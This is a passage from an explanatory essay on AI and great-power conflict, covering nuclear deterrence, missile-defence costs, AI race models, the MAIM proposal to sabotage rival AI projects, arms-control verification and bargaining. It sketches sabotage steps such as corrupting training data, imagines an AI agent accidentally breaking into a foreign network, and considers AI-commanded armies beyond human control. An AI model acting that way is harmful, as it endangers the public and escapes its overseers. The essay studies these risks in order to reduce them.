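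### Disabling the command network

An attacker might not need to find the weapons if it could stop anyone from ordering their use. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to help block such an order, and the hardest to assess from outside. The American command system combines more than 150 separate systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and communications links, and some of them almost certainly have security flaws. By December 2026, AI models could break into AISI's hardest simulated network without human help.

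That test is weak evidence about nuclear networks, since the models could attack a working copy of the target several times. A hostile government would have to build its own replica of a secret network from whatever its spies had learned. If it tested its attack on the real network, the owner might notice and take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. Countries also keep backup systems that use different software and radio frequencies, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. The weapons themselves are even harder to hack because, as Goldstein and Salib note, they are not connected to networks and can work with technology from the 1950s.

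Cutting communications would not necessarily prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership, and Russia reportedly still maintains it. Fearon adds that an attacker could probably disable a command network only temporarily. Cyberattacks would therefore mainly help an attacker that could also destroy the weapons while the network was down.

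### Shooting down the missiles

A country with a good enough missile defence could stop a rival's retaliation by destroying the missiles in flight. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, at about 20 times the speed of sound, and can release decoys alongside real warheads. AI could help predict the missiles' paths, tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors.

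The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale estimates that each has a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance of stopping that warhead to 96 percent, but the 44 interceptors can then cover only 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is about 63 percent. A single surviving submarine could launch many more than 11 warheads.

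Donald Trump's planned missile shield, Golden Dome, would add interceptors in orbit. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system of this kind would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. More than 60 percent of that would pay for 7,800 orbital interceptors, which could engage only ten missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The CBO concluded that the system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

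The CBO estimated the cost of an illustrative design because the administration had not published its own. The general in charge of Golden Dome disputes such figures, telling lawmakers that outside groups just multiply the cost of older systems (NPR, 2026, *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion*). But he has also conceded that orbital interceptors may be too expensive to build (Washington Technology, 2026, *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds*). In November, Republican-led Senate appropriators cut Trump's $17 billion request for the programme in a draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

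A rival can also evade missile defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could attack coastal cities, partly because it worries about American missile defences. Hypersonic missiles can change course in flight. Fearon thinks that a desperate country might smuggle bombs across a border. Pimpale is less impressed by Poseidon because it can threaten only targets near the sea and sonar might detect it.

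### Could AI make defence cheaper than attack?

Defending against missiles has usually cost much more than attacking with them. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could reverse this. The paper uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralizing it. In its example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a rival can defeat the defence by building more missiles. If AI automated most engineering and the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, each dollar spent on interceptors would stop ten dollars' worth of missiles.

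Pimpale imagines that a country with such an advantage would use satellites and underwater drones to find its rival's weapons, strike first, and use its interceptors against whatever survived. Neither the strike nor the defence would have to be perfect. Suppose again that an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. If it could also reliably stop the missiles from any three surviving launchers, its chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 37 to 98 percent. The attacker would still face disaster if a single mistake affected the whole strike and left most of the launchers intact, and Pimpale agrees that no likely defence could stop an intact arsenal.

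He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would not be enough to produce the reversal in his example, because the interceptor would still cost $1 million, the same as the missile. Getting it down to $100,000 takes a hundredfold reduction. The result also depends on what happens to the rival's costs:

| Leader's costs fall | Rival's costs fall | Interceptor | Missile | Cost of stopping $1 of missiles |
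|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Not at all | $10 million | $1 million | $10 |
| 10-fold | Not at all | $1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| 100-fold | Not at all | $100,000 | $1 million | $0.10 |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1 |
| 100-fold | 100-fold | $100,000 | $10,000 | $10 |

If the rival has comparable AI and uses it equally well, its missiles also become cheaper and the original ratio returns. The ratio might still shift somewhat, because AI would probably cut the cost of interceptors more than that of missile silos, which take a lot of manual labour. But Pimpale's argument is mainly about a rival that lacks comparable AI, as his article's title indicates.

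### Are the savings realistic?

Pimpale bases his forecast partly on the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 percent. Even if AI made all of this free, 31 to 51 percent of the companies' costs would remain, so their costs would fall only two- to threefold. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to remove 68 to 80 percent of the remaining costs, which include materials, components and technicians' work.

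Some of those costs could fall substantially. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for engineering and testing, which the supplier can spread over only a few sales. The price could conceivably fall tenfold if AI also transforms the suppliers, but tests on real hardware would still take time and money.

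Pimpale forecasts that the price of a ground-based interceptor will fall from about $70 million to $3 million, and thinks a more efficient company could make one for about a quarter of today's price even without advanced AI. Each interceptor now sits in a silo that costs about $21 million. If the silo's cost stayed the same, the combined cost would fall from $91 million to $24 million, or less than fourfold. He suggests that several interceptors could share a launch site, which would reduce the cost per interceptor.

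Pimpale's estimate for interceptors in orbit is far more optimistic. He thinks 100,000 of them might cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each including launch. The CBO's figures come to roughly $94 million each, more than 400 times as much, though they include 20 years of upkeep. Half of Pimpale's budget is for launches, and he assumes launch prices will fall from about $1,600 to $100 a kilogram. At today's price, the launches would cost $160 billion. Analysts told Albon (2025), in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say*, that the interceptors are the main expense, so cheaper launches alone would not close the gap with the CBO's figures.

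Orbital interceptors are also an inefficient way to stop several missiles from the same submarine, because only interceptors passing nearby at the right moment can help. Pimpale estimates that each extra missile in the salvo would require another 10,000 interceptors in orbit. Even at his prices, these would cost $2 billion, so a rival with an intact arsenal could easily afford to overwhelm the system. If the leader's first strike destroyed 99 percent of the rival's missiles, however, the rival would have to build about 100 missiles for each additional survivor, and the leader would spend about $20 million for each missile the rival built. The defence is therefore affordable only if the first strike destroys nearly all of the rival's missiles.

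The leader would also have to stay ahead long enough to build all this. Pimpale estimates that going from a sufficient lead in AI to being able to carry out such an attack would take two to five years. The best Chinese models have recently been about one to eight months behind American ones. If that gap held, China would have the same engineering ability for most of the construction period. Pimpale thinks the gap could grow if governments kept AI research secret and the leader's AI sped up its own development.

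### Fearon's argument that countermeasures would hold

Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together, while the defender could keep adding complications. For example, no AI could predict where a commander would send missile trucks if the commander decided by flipping a coin in private. An AI that could see the trucks might still follow them after they left, so the coin would protect them only if they could also hide. Fearon's argument relies on hiding, decoys, extra weapons and several ways to deliver them.

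Winter-Levy also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that some of the problems in finding every weapon may be impossible for any computer to solve in practice. He is not sure he would go that far, but he agrees with Fearon that the attacker has the harder job, because the defender only has to make the attack's success uncertain.

Fearon objects when people credit AI with a new power each time somebody thinks of a defence. For example, if a country disconnects its nuclear systems from outside networks, someone can reply that AI will brainwash the people who run them. Fearon considers this fanciful but admits that he has no answer to an AI that could do it. His argument is therefore stronger against foreseeable technologies than against unknown ones that superintelligence might invent.

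A very fast takeoff would weaken Fearon's argument because countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI gives the attacker new abilities faster than other countries can protect their weapons. Covering roads or moving submarines might take weeks or months, and building new submarines takes years. If takeoff lasted only a few weeks, a rival six months behind might have too little time to respond, even if it would eventually have developed equally good AI.

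The rival would also have to notice the danger. It could hardly miss 100,000 interceptors in orbit or millions of sensors in the sea, but it would see no change if the leader used better AI to analyse satellite images it already had. A sudden improvement in analysis is therefore more likely than a huge construction programme to catch a rival unprepared. The leader would still have to trust the analysis, prepare its forces and decide to attack, and Winter-Levy expects governments to do all this much more slowly than the technology improves. Countries can also shorten the dangerous period by putting up cheap defences before they know whether a fast takeoff is coming.

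### The danger of a shorter trigger

Many measures that protect a country's ability to retaliate also make accidents more likely. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack may adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, before anything has landed. It would then have only minutes to recognize a false alarm. A government that expects to lose contact with its forces may let junior commanders decide to launch, or leave the decision to an automatic system. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

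Small increases in yearly risk add up over time. If the chance of an accidental nuclear launch were 0.1 percent a year, it would be about 2 percent over 20 years. If nervous governments raised it to 1 percent a year, the 20-year chance would be about 18 percent. Nobody knows the real probabilities. A country might accept a larger risk of accidents if it believed its rival was about to disarm it.

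That belief can be dangerous even if it is wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that leaders act on what they think AI can do. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns in his chapter that a government that thinks a rival is close to neutralizing its weapons may feel it has to strike first. The rival may see the preparations and conclude that it has to act even sooner. Fearon considers this kind of mutual fear in a crisis more likely to cause a nuclear war than a planned first strike is.

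Uncertainty about AI could also make leaders more cautious, because an attacker that suspects its own information is false has less reason to strike. But uncertainty cannot prevent a false alarm, and a country that launches on warning has very little time to recognize one. China and the United States have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. However, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the nuclear powers have not agreed on what that means or how to verify it.

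## What rivals can do before a lead becomes decisive

A leader in AI needs time to turn its lead into control over other countries, and its rivals can use that time to stop it. They have five main options:

| Option | What it requires | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Racing harder | Chips, electricity, researchers and ideas to copy | The leader's AI improves faster than the follower can |
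| Joining forces | Partners with resources that the leader needs | The leader can replace those resources or win over the partners |
| Sabotage | Good intelligence about the project and a way to reach it | The leader hides or disperses the project, or finishes it |
| Preventive war | Targets within reach and a willingness to risk nuclear war | The leader can block the attack or prevent retaliation |
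| Negotiated limits | A reliable way to detect cheating | Advanced AI needs too few chips for anyone to monitor |

### Racing harder

A rival's most obvious response is to try to catch up. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was building its own supply. He thought it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expect more American restrictions to push China further towards self-sufficiency.

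Catching up becomes much harder if AI speeds up the leader's research but not the follower's. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the leader's research becomes four times as fast. A year later, the leader has made four years of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one, so the gap has grown to three and a half years. A follower with comparable AI could speed up too. But in a close race, both sides have a reason to skip precautions that would slow them down.

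### How much safety a race costs

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned skill level, *c*, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

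A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. With *n* teams, each making its best choice given what the others do, the levels of safety are:

| What the teams know | Safety (never more than 1) |
|---|---|
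| Nobody's skill, not even their own | μ / (*ne*) |
| Only their own skill | *c* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*e*) |
| Everyone's skill | For the leading team, its lead in skill / *e* |

The last formula shows how a close rival limits the leader's choice of safety level. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.4, the runner-up would cut its own safety to overtake the leader rather than lose. The leader therefore chooses 0.4 and accepts a 60 percent chance of disaster. With enmity of 0.5, the runner-up would gain less from cutting its safety, so the leader could choose 0.8 and reduce the chance of disaster to 20 percent.

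If μ is 2, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of competitors usually make this race more dangerous. But an extra team can reduce the danger if skill matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner is then more likely to be skilled enough to take full safety precautions and still win.

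When rivals have comparable AI, the leader is only slightly ahead and has little room for caution. But the model assumes that one team wins everything. If the losers could keep their independence, *e* would be lower and the teams would cut fewer corners. Unlike governments, the teams in the model also can't negotiate with or attack each other.

### Joining forces against the leader

Countries that are behind could pool their chips and research. This would not be enough against the United States, which has much more AI computing power than all other countries combined, including its allies.

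A coalition could do more by withholding supplies the leader needs. The United States depends on Dutch machines for making advanced chips and on Taiwan for many of the chips themselves. In Sytsma's simulations, a broad effort to deny the leader such supplies usually worked unless there was an intelligence explosion. But the Netherlands and Taiwan rely on American military protection, so they would be unlikely to join China in such an effort. A coalition against a Chinese lead would be easier to form, since the United States and its allies already restrict China's access to chips.

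China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times. The partnerships may bring Chinese companies customers and influence, but developing countries generally have little computing power to contribute.

A coalition also has to stay united. The leader can offer individual members cheap AI or protection, and each member would rather let the others bear the burden of a confrontation. The coalition has to act before the leader learns to make the missing supplies itself.

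### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A country that can't catch up might try to slow the leader down. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it produce a decisive advantage. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

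The threat is against the AI project, at least to begin with. A rival could gradually increase the pressure:

1. Spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly damage the project, for example by corrupting its training data or making its chips fail more often.
3. Openly use cyberattacks against data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Attack those sites physically.
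5. Threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI.

The trigger for rivals to act is an attempt to gain AI powerful enough to let its owner dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues think the most dangerous route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI research runs without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take a year. A rival would have reason to fear the result whether the leader kept control of the AI or lost it.

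Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to deter because a government that expects its project to fail has little reason to start it. Large data centres are hard to protect. Those above ground are vulnerable to hypersonic missiles. Building them underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still sabotage the construction.

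*Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers, but that they would have to keep it stable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. Governments could similarly agree not to fortify their data centres. They could also build the data centres far from cities, explain in advance how they would respond to particular projects, and allow inspections. To protect secrets, an AI inspector might examine a site's code and report only whether the site complied.

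### Could a rival detect the project and stop it?

*Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Its author is David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. He thinks the biggest problem is that the proposal lacks a clear red line that a foreign government could monitor. Even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and its abilities may improve further after training.

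AI also takes over research gradually, as it has at Anthropic, which makes it hard for a rival to decide when to attack. A rival that waited until research was fully automated might act too late, but if it attacked when AI led a quarter of the research, its target would be an ordinary company that sold software worldwide.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics by arguing that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. The United States has not specified exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has tested the limit by shutting down its power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect inspections to make the lines clearer over time. Abecassis considers this circular because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspections, but a government needs inspections to know when sabotage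 is justified.

The two sides also disagree about how much time a rival would have to respond. Abecassis thinks automated research might produce a decisive advantage within days or weeks, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest this would take months or years. If Abecassis is right, even excellent intelligence gathering might warn a rival too late.

A project may also survive an attack. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11 percent of an AI project's chips and progress depended only on the number of chips, a year's work would take about 13 and a half months. Developers can restart from a saved copy and spread their chips across several sites with different equipment. They can store copies of a finished model anywhere. In war games that Abecassis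 has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, but this only slowed them down.

Sabotage that sets the leader back by six weeks cancels a six-week lead but hardly affects a two-year lead. It is therefore most useful between countries with comparable AI, provided the victim doesn't do equal damage in return.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a determined attacker could do much more harm than Abecassis expects, because security at most AI companies is weak and the supply of chips is fragile enough to interrupt for months or years. Defending against these attacks would also slow the leader down. But a government might still think the attempt worth the risk. If it values world domination at 100, not trying at 0, and a wrecked project at −10, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 91 percent chance of succeeding. If the rival also threatened other targets, so that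 the government valued failure at −100, anything more than a 50 percent chance would be enough to deter it. This is why Abecassis expects MAIM to depend on threats of wider war.

### Could sabotage lead to war?

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an advantage over MAIM because a nuclear attack is a clear signal to respond. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warn that a government might attack too early because it had overestimated a rival's progress. They also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter, since a country that gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses much the same as it would if the project were sabotaged.

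Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Governments would spy on each other and prepare attacks anyway, so it is better for them to discuss their limits and start with small, reversible steps. MAIM also doesn't depend on retaliation, so it could work even if the victim never learned who had attacked. This answers part of Wildeford's comparison. But training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and when attacks are anonymous, a government that suspected sabotage might retaliate against an innocent country.

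### The more decisive the prize, the stronger the reason to attack

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the best reason for the United States to race to superintelligence is also a reason not to race. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might risk a limited war to stop it.

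Suppose a limited war would do a rival 20 units of harm and foreign domination would do it 100. Attacking the leader makes sense if it reduces the chance of domination by more than 20 percentage points. If coming second would do only 10 units of harm, attacking would never be worthwhile, but the leader would have much less to gain by racing.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

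- Its rivals don't realize how important superintelligence is.
- It can hide its progress.
- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning the race themselves.

They reject ignorance because, if rivals were ignorant, the United States would have no competitor to race against. But a government may know that AI is important and spend heavily on it without believing that a rival is about to become invincible. It might then compete but not attack, and change its mind only when it was too late.

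Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy unlikely because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, a lot of electricity and many researchers. A rival could see the buildings but would find it harder to tell what was running inside them, especially during a software intelligence explosion, which needs no extra chips. Outsiders also overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used to train its 2026 models. Secrecy is therefore most plausible if progress is very fast, which is also when Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage is most likely.

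Countries with comparable AI are the most likely to hope they can still win the race. If the best Chinese models are only months behind, China may prefer catching up to starting a war. But both sides then have to put almost everything into the race, and the United States loses the comfortable lead it wanted for safety work. Successful spying has a similar effect because it helps the follower keep up, but a follower whose spying fails has more reason to attack.

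### Would both sides rather hold back?

Katzke and Futerman also reject the common description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. They describe it as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing alone is worth only 2 because it could lead to war, a loss of control over the AI or the end of democracy at home.

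With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same, so inspections would not have to be perfect. But this threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to be the only country that holds back. If domination by a rival is worth −100 instead of 0, a country needs to be about 93 percent sure that its rival will hold back too. People who regard foreign domination as a catastrophe can therefore agree that the situation is a trust dilemma and still insist on very strict inspections.

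### Preventive war and the question of China's intentions

Governments have considered attacking rivals to keep them from gaining powerful weapons. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme, but it did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that fear of AI would lead to war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's AI programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over something that looks harmless.

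The risk of war would rise if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles near its coast. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again to avoid falling under a rival's power. An AI race could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, because the island makes so many advanced chips and China claims it as its territory.

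China may not be racing to superintelligence at all. It doesn't clearly talk or act that way in public, and neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons. The idea of a race comes mostly from the United States, where technology companies can use it to argue against regulation. The American government hasn't always acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China.

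Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* similarly describes China as treating AI more as a means to economic growth than as a race with a finish line. But Xi Jinping has told the country to "take the lead" in AI, and public statements can't rule out a secret project. Rendall and colleagues also warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

### What the American and Chinese governments have agreed

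During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. The two official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

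Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

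None of these agreements limits how powerful either country's AI can become, so they would not stop either country from pulling ahead. The incident channel could still help if, for example, an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network and China suspected an attack. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this kind of dialogue as a way to share information rather than a negotiation, though it might lead to informal understandings.

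### Why limits on AI are hard to verify

Governments often fail to agree on arms control because inspections thorough enough to confirm that a country is complying may also reveal how to attack it. Limits work best when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology isn't spread throughout the armed forces and the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence projects might meet both because such projects need unusually large data centres.

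A ban would have drawbacks even if it worked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one but acknowledges that it would affect countries' technological leads, might expose sensitive information and would hurt industry and financial markets. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run, so monitoring big data centres may only delay it.

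### The plan for mutual transparency in "AI 2040"

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published "AI 2040", a proposal for using that time. The United States and China would agree to ban rapid intelligence explosions, so that superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. Kokotajlo explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the deal would also require complete transparency about AI research. Each side could see whether the other was getting ahead, and both could use the same discoveries, which would make a large lead harder to build.

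*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) summarizes Plan A, under which inspectors would track 98.5 percent of AI chips at audited sites, using technology that would take one or two years to develop. AI would improve quickly in the early 2030s, then pause at the level of human geniuses while researchers worked on safety. The plan assumes that countries would need about ten years to build computing power that inspectors could not track.

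Even at 98.5 percent, the missing 1.5 percent of the world's current AI computing power would equal about 250,000 H100 chips. That is far too few to match the rest of the world openly, but it might be enough for a secret project if algorithms became much more efficient.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than technology. The plan puts the chance that something like it will happen at only 3 to 15 percent. It also estimates a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years, or about 6 percent a year. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan assumes the political change it needs. The plan is presented as a recommendation, not a forecast. Still, a government that expects the agreement to fail has a reason to prepare for a race while the agreement lasts.

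## What happens if several powers keep comparable AI

If copying, sabotage or a treaty kept several powers level, none of them could impose its vision of society on the rest. Each might keep its own, and democracies, one-party states and religious governments could coexist. But they would first have to avoid a war over the resources that advanced AI puts within reach. They would also have to compete without giving up what made their societies different.

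### Why rivals might agree to share

Suppose two powers, A and B, both want resources worth 100 units, such as the energy and minerals of the solar system. If they fought, A would have a 60 percent chance of winning everything and B a 40 percent chance, and each would lose 10 units in the war whoever won. On average, A would get 50 units from fighting (60 minus 10) and B would get 30. Both would do better by splitting the resources 60 to 40, or in any other way that gave A between 50 and 70 units.

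A more destructive war widens the range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. If each side lost 25 units by fighting, both would be better off with any split that gave A between 35 and 85. Between nuclear powers with comparable AI, the range could be very wide.

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war widens further if each extra unit matters less to them once they have plenty. Suppose four times as many resources are only twice as valuable to them, and a war leaves the winner with 90 units and the loser with nothing. Fighting is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 32 units to A and a guaranteed 14 to B. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi quotes Ben Garfinkel's argument that growing wealth should therefore make conflict less attractive, even though there is more to steal. But Assadi warns that this depends on how people happen to feel about wealth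 today. A movement that wanted to fill as much of the universe as possible with its own kind of society would always want more resources.

### Three ways the bargain can fail

Countries do fight wars that leave both sides worse off. To explain why, Assadi draws on an account James Fearon published in 1995, long before his work on AI and nuclear weapons.

One cause is private information. Suppose A has a secret weapon and correctly puts its chance of winning at 85 percent, while B still thinks its own chance is 40 percent. A now wants at least 75 units and B wants at least 30, but only 100 are available. A could show B the weapon, but B might then find a defence against it.

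AI could make such mistakes more common. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, which even experts measure badly. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems, so both sides could expect to win.

Even if A and B agree about their chances, B may not trust A to keep its word. Suppose they split the resources 60 to 40, and A uses its larger share to raise its chance of winning a war to 90 percent. B could then expect to gain nothing from fighting (10 units minus the 10 it would lose by fighting), so A could demand nearly everything. If B foresees this, it may prefer to fight at once, while it can still expect 30 units. Businesses can rely on courts to enforce their contracts, but no court can force a great power to keep a treaty.

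The prize may also be hard to divide. Fearon's example is a dispute over the throne of Spain, and a future equivalent might be command of a single world army. The two sides could draw lots, with a 60 percent chance for A, which would give each side the same odds as a war without the destruction. But the loser would still have an army and could refuse to accept the result, so each side would again have to trust the other.

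### Could AI make agreements easier to trust?

Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might help governments monitor arms control agreements and make binding commitments. Assadi describes several ways this could work, most of them speculative.

Cryptography might reduce the problem of private information. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The United States cannot easily prove that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack, because the evidence might help an enemy find them. If a future system could confirm that enough weapons would survive without revealing how to find them, a rival would have less reason to risk a first strike. Reliable lie detectors could show whether a leader was bluffing. But the same technology might improve deception, and Assadi does not think anyone can be confident about whether detection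 or deception will improve more.

Countries could make their promises credible by handing over a large deposit that they would lose if they cheated. Jon Hovi and his collaborators proposed this for environmental treaties. If A could gain 30 units by breaking its agreement with B, a deposit of 40 would remove the temptation, provided A could not seize it back. Two great powers would struggle to find a third party strong enough to hold the money, though software that neither side controls might hold it instead.

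A more ambitious proposal is for rivals to jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement whatever their makers later wanted. But each side would worry that the other had hidden something in the design. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, asked for software that appeared to check nuclear warheads honestly during disarmament but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program looked harmless but could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for destroying weapons it had kept.

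Some writers expect AI systems to avoid this problem by reading each other's code and rewriting themselves so that they can't break a promise. Assadi doubts this because, if future AI resembles today's, its code will consist largely of enormous tables of numbers that the AI may understand no better than people understand their own brains. Even if AI systems could make reliable commitments, governments could use them to make threats as well as promises. For example, a government could blackmail a rival with an AI that was certain to attack unless the rival surrendered territory.

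Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists agreements to share power after AGI among the measures that require work in advance. While nobody knows who will come out ahead, every government has some reason to sign such an agreement, because it would protect that government if it lost, but a government that is already winning has much less reason to sign.

### Competition that nobody chose

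Avoiding war would not guarantee that each society could live as it wanted. Early farmers were more malnourished and sicker than hunter-gatherers, yet farming spread across nearly the whole world. Farming could feed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Assadi calls this kind of outcome an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

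If one of several powers with comparable AI gained an edge by letting AI command its army, its rivals would have to do the same or risk defeat. They might all end up with armies that no person controlled, even though each would have preferred to keep people in charge.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines human minds that run on computers and save money by handing over their abilities to specialized software, starting with arithmetic and ending with decisions about their own lives. Minds that do everything themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out. The result could be a rich, complicated civilization with nobody conscious in it. In a milder version, minds stay conscious but spend all their time working, because humour, love and sport no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom presents both outcomes as possibilities and argues that if competition does lead toward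 either, only a singleton could prevent it.

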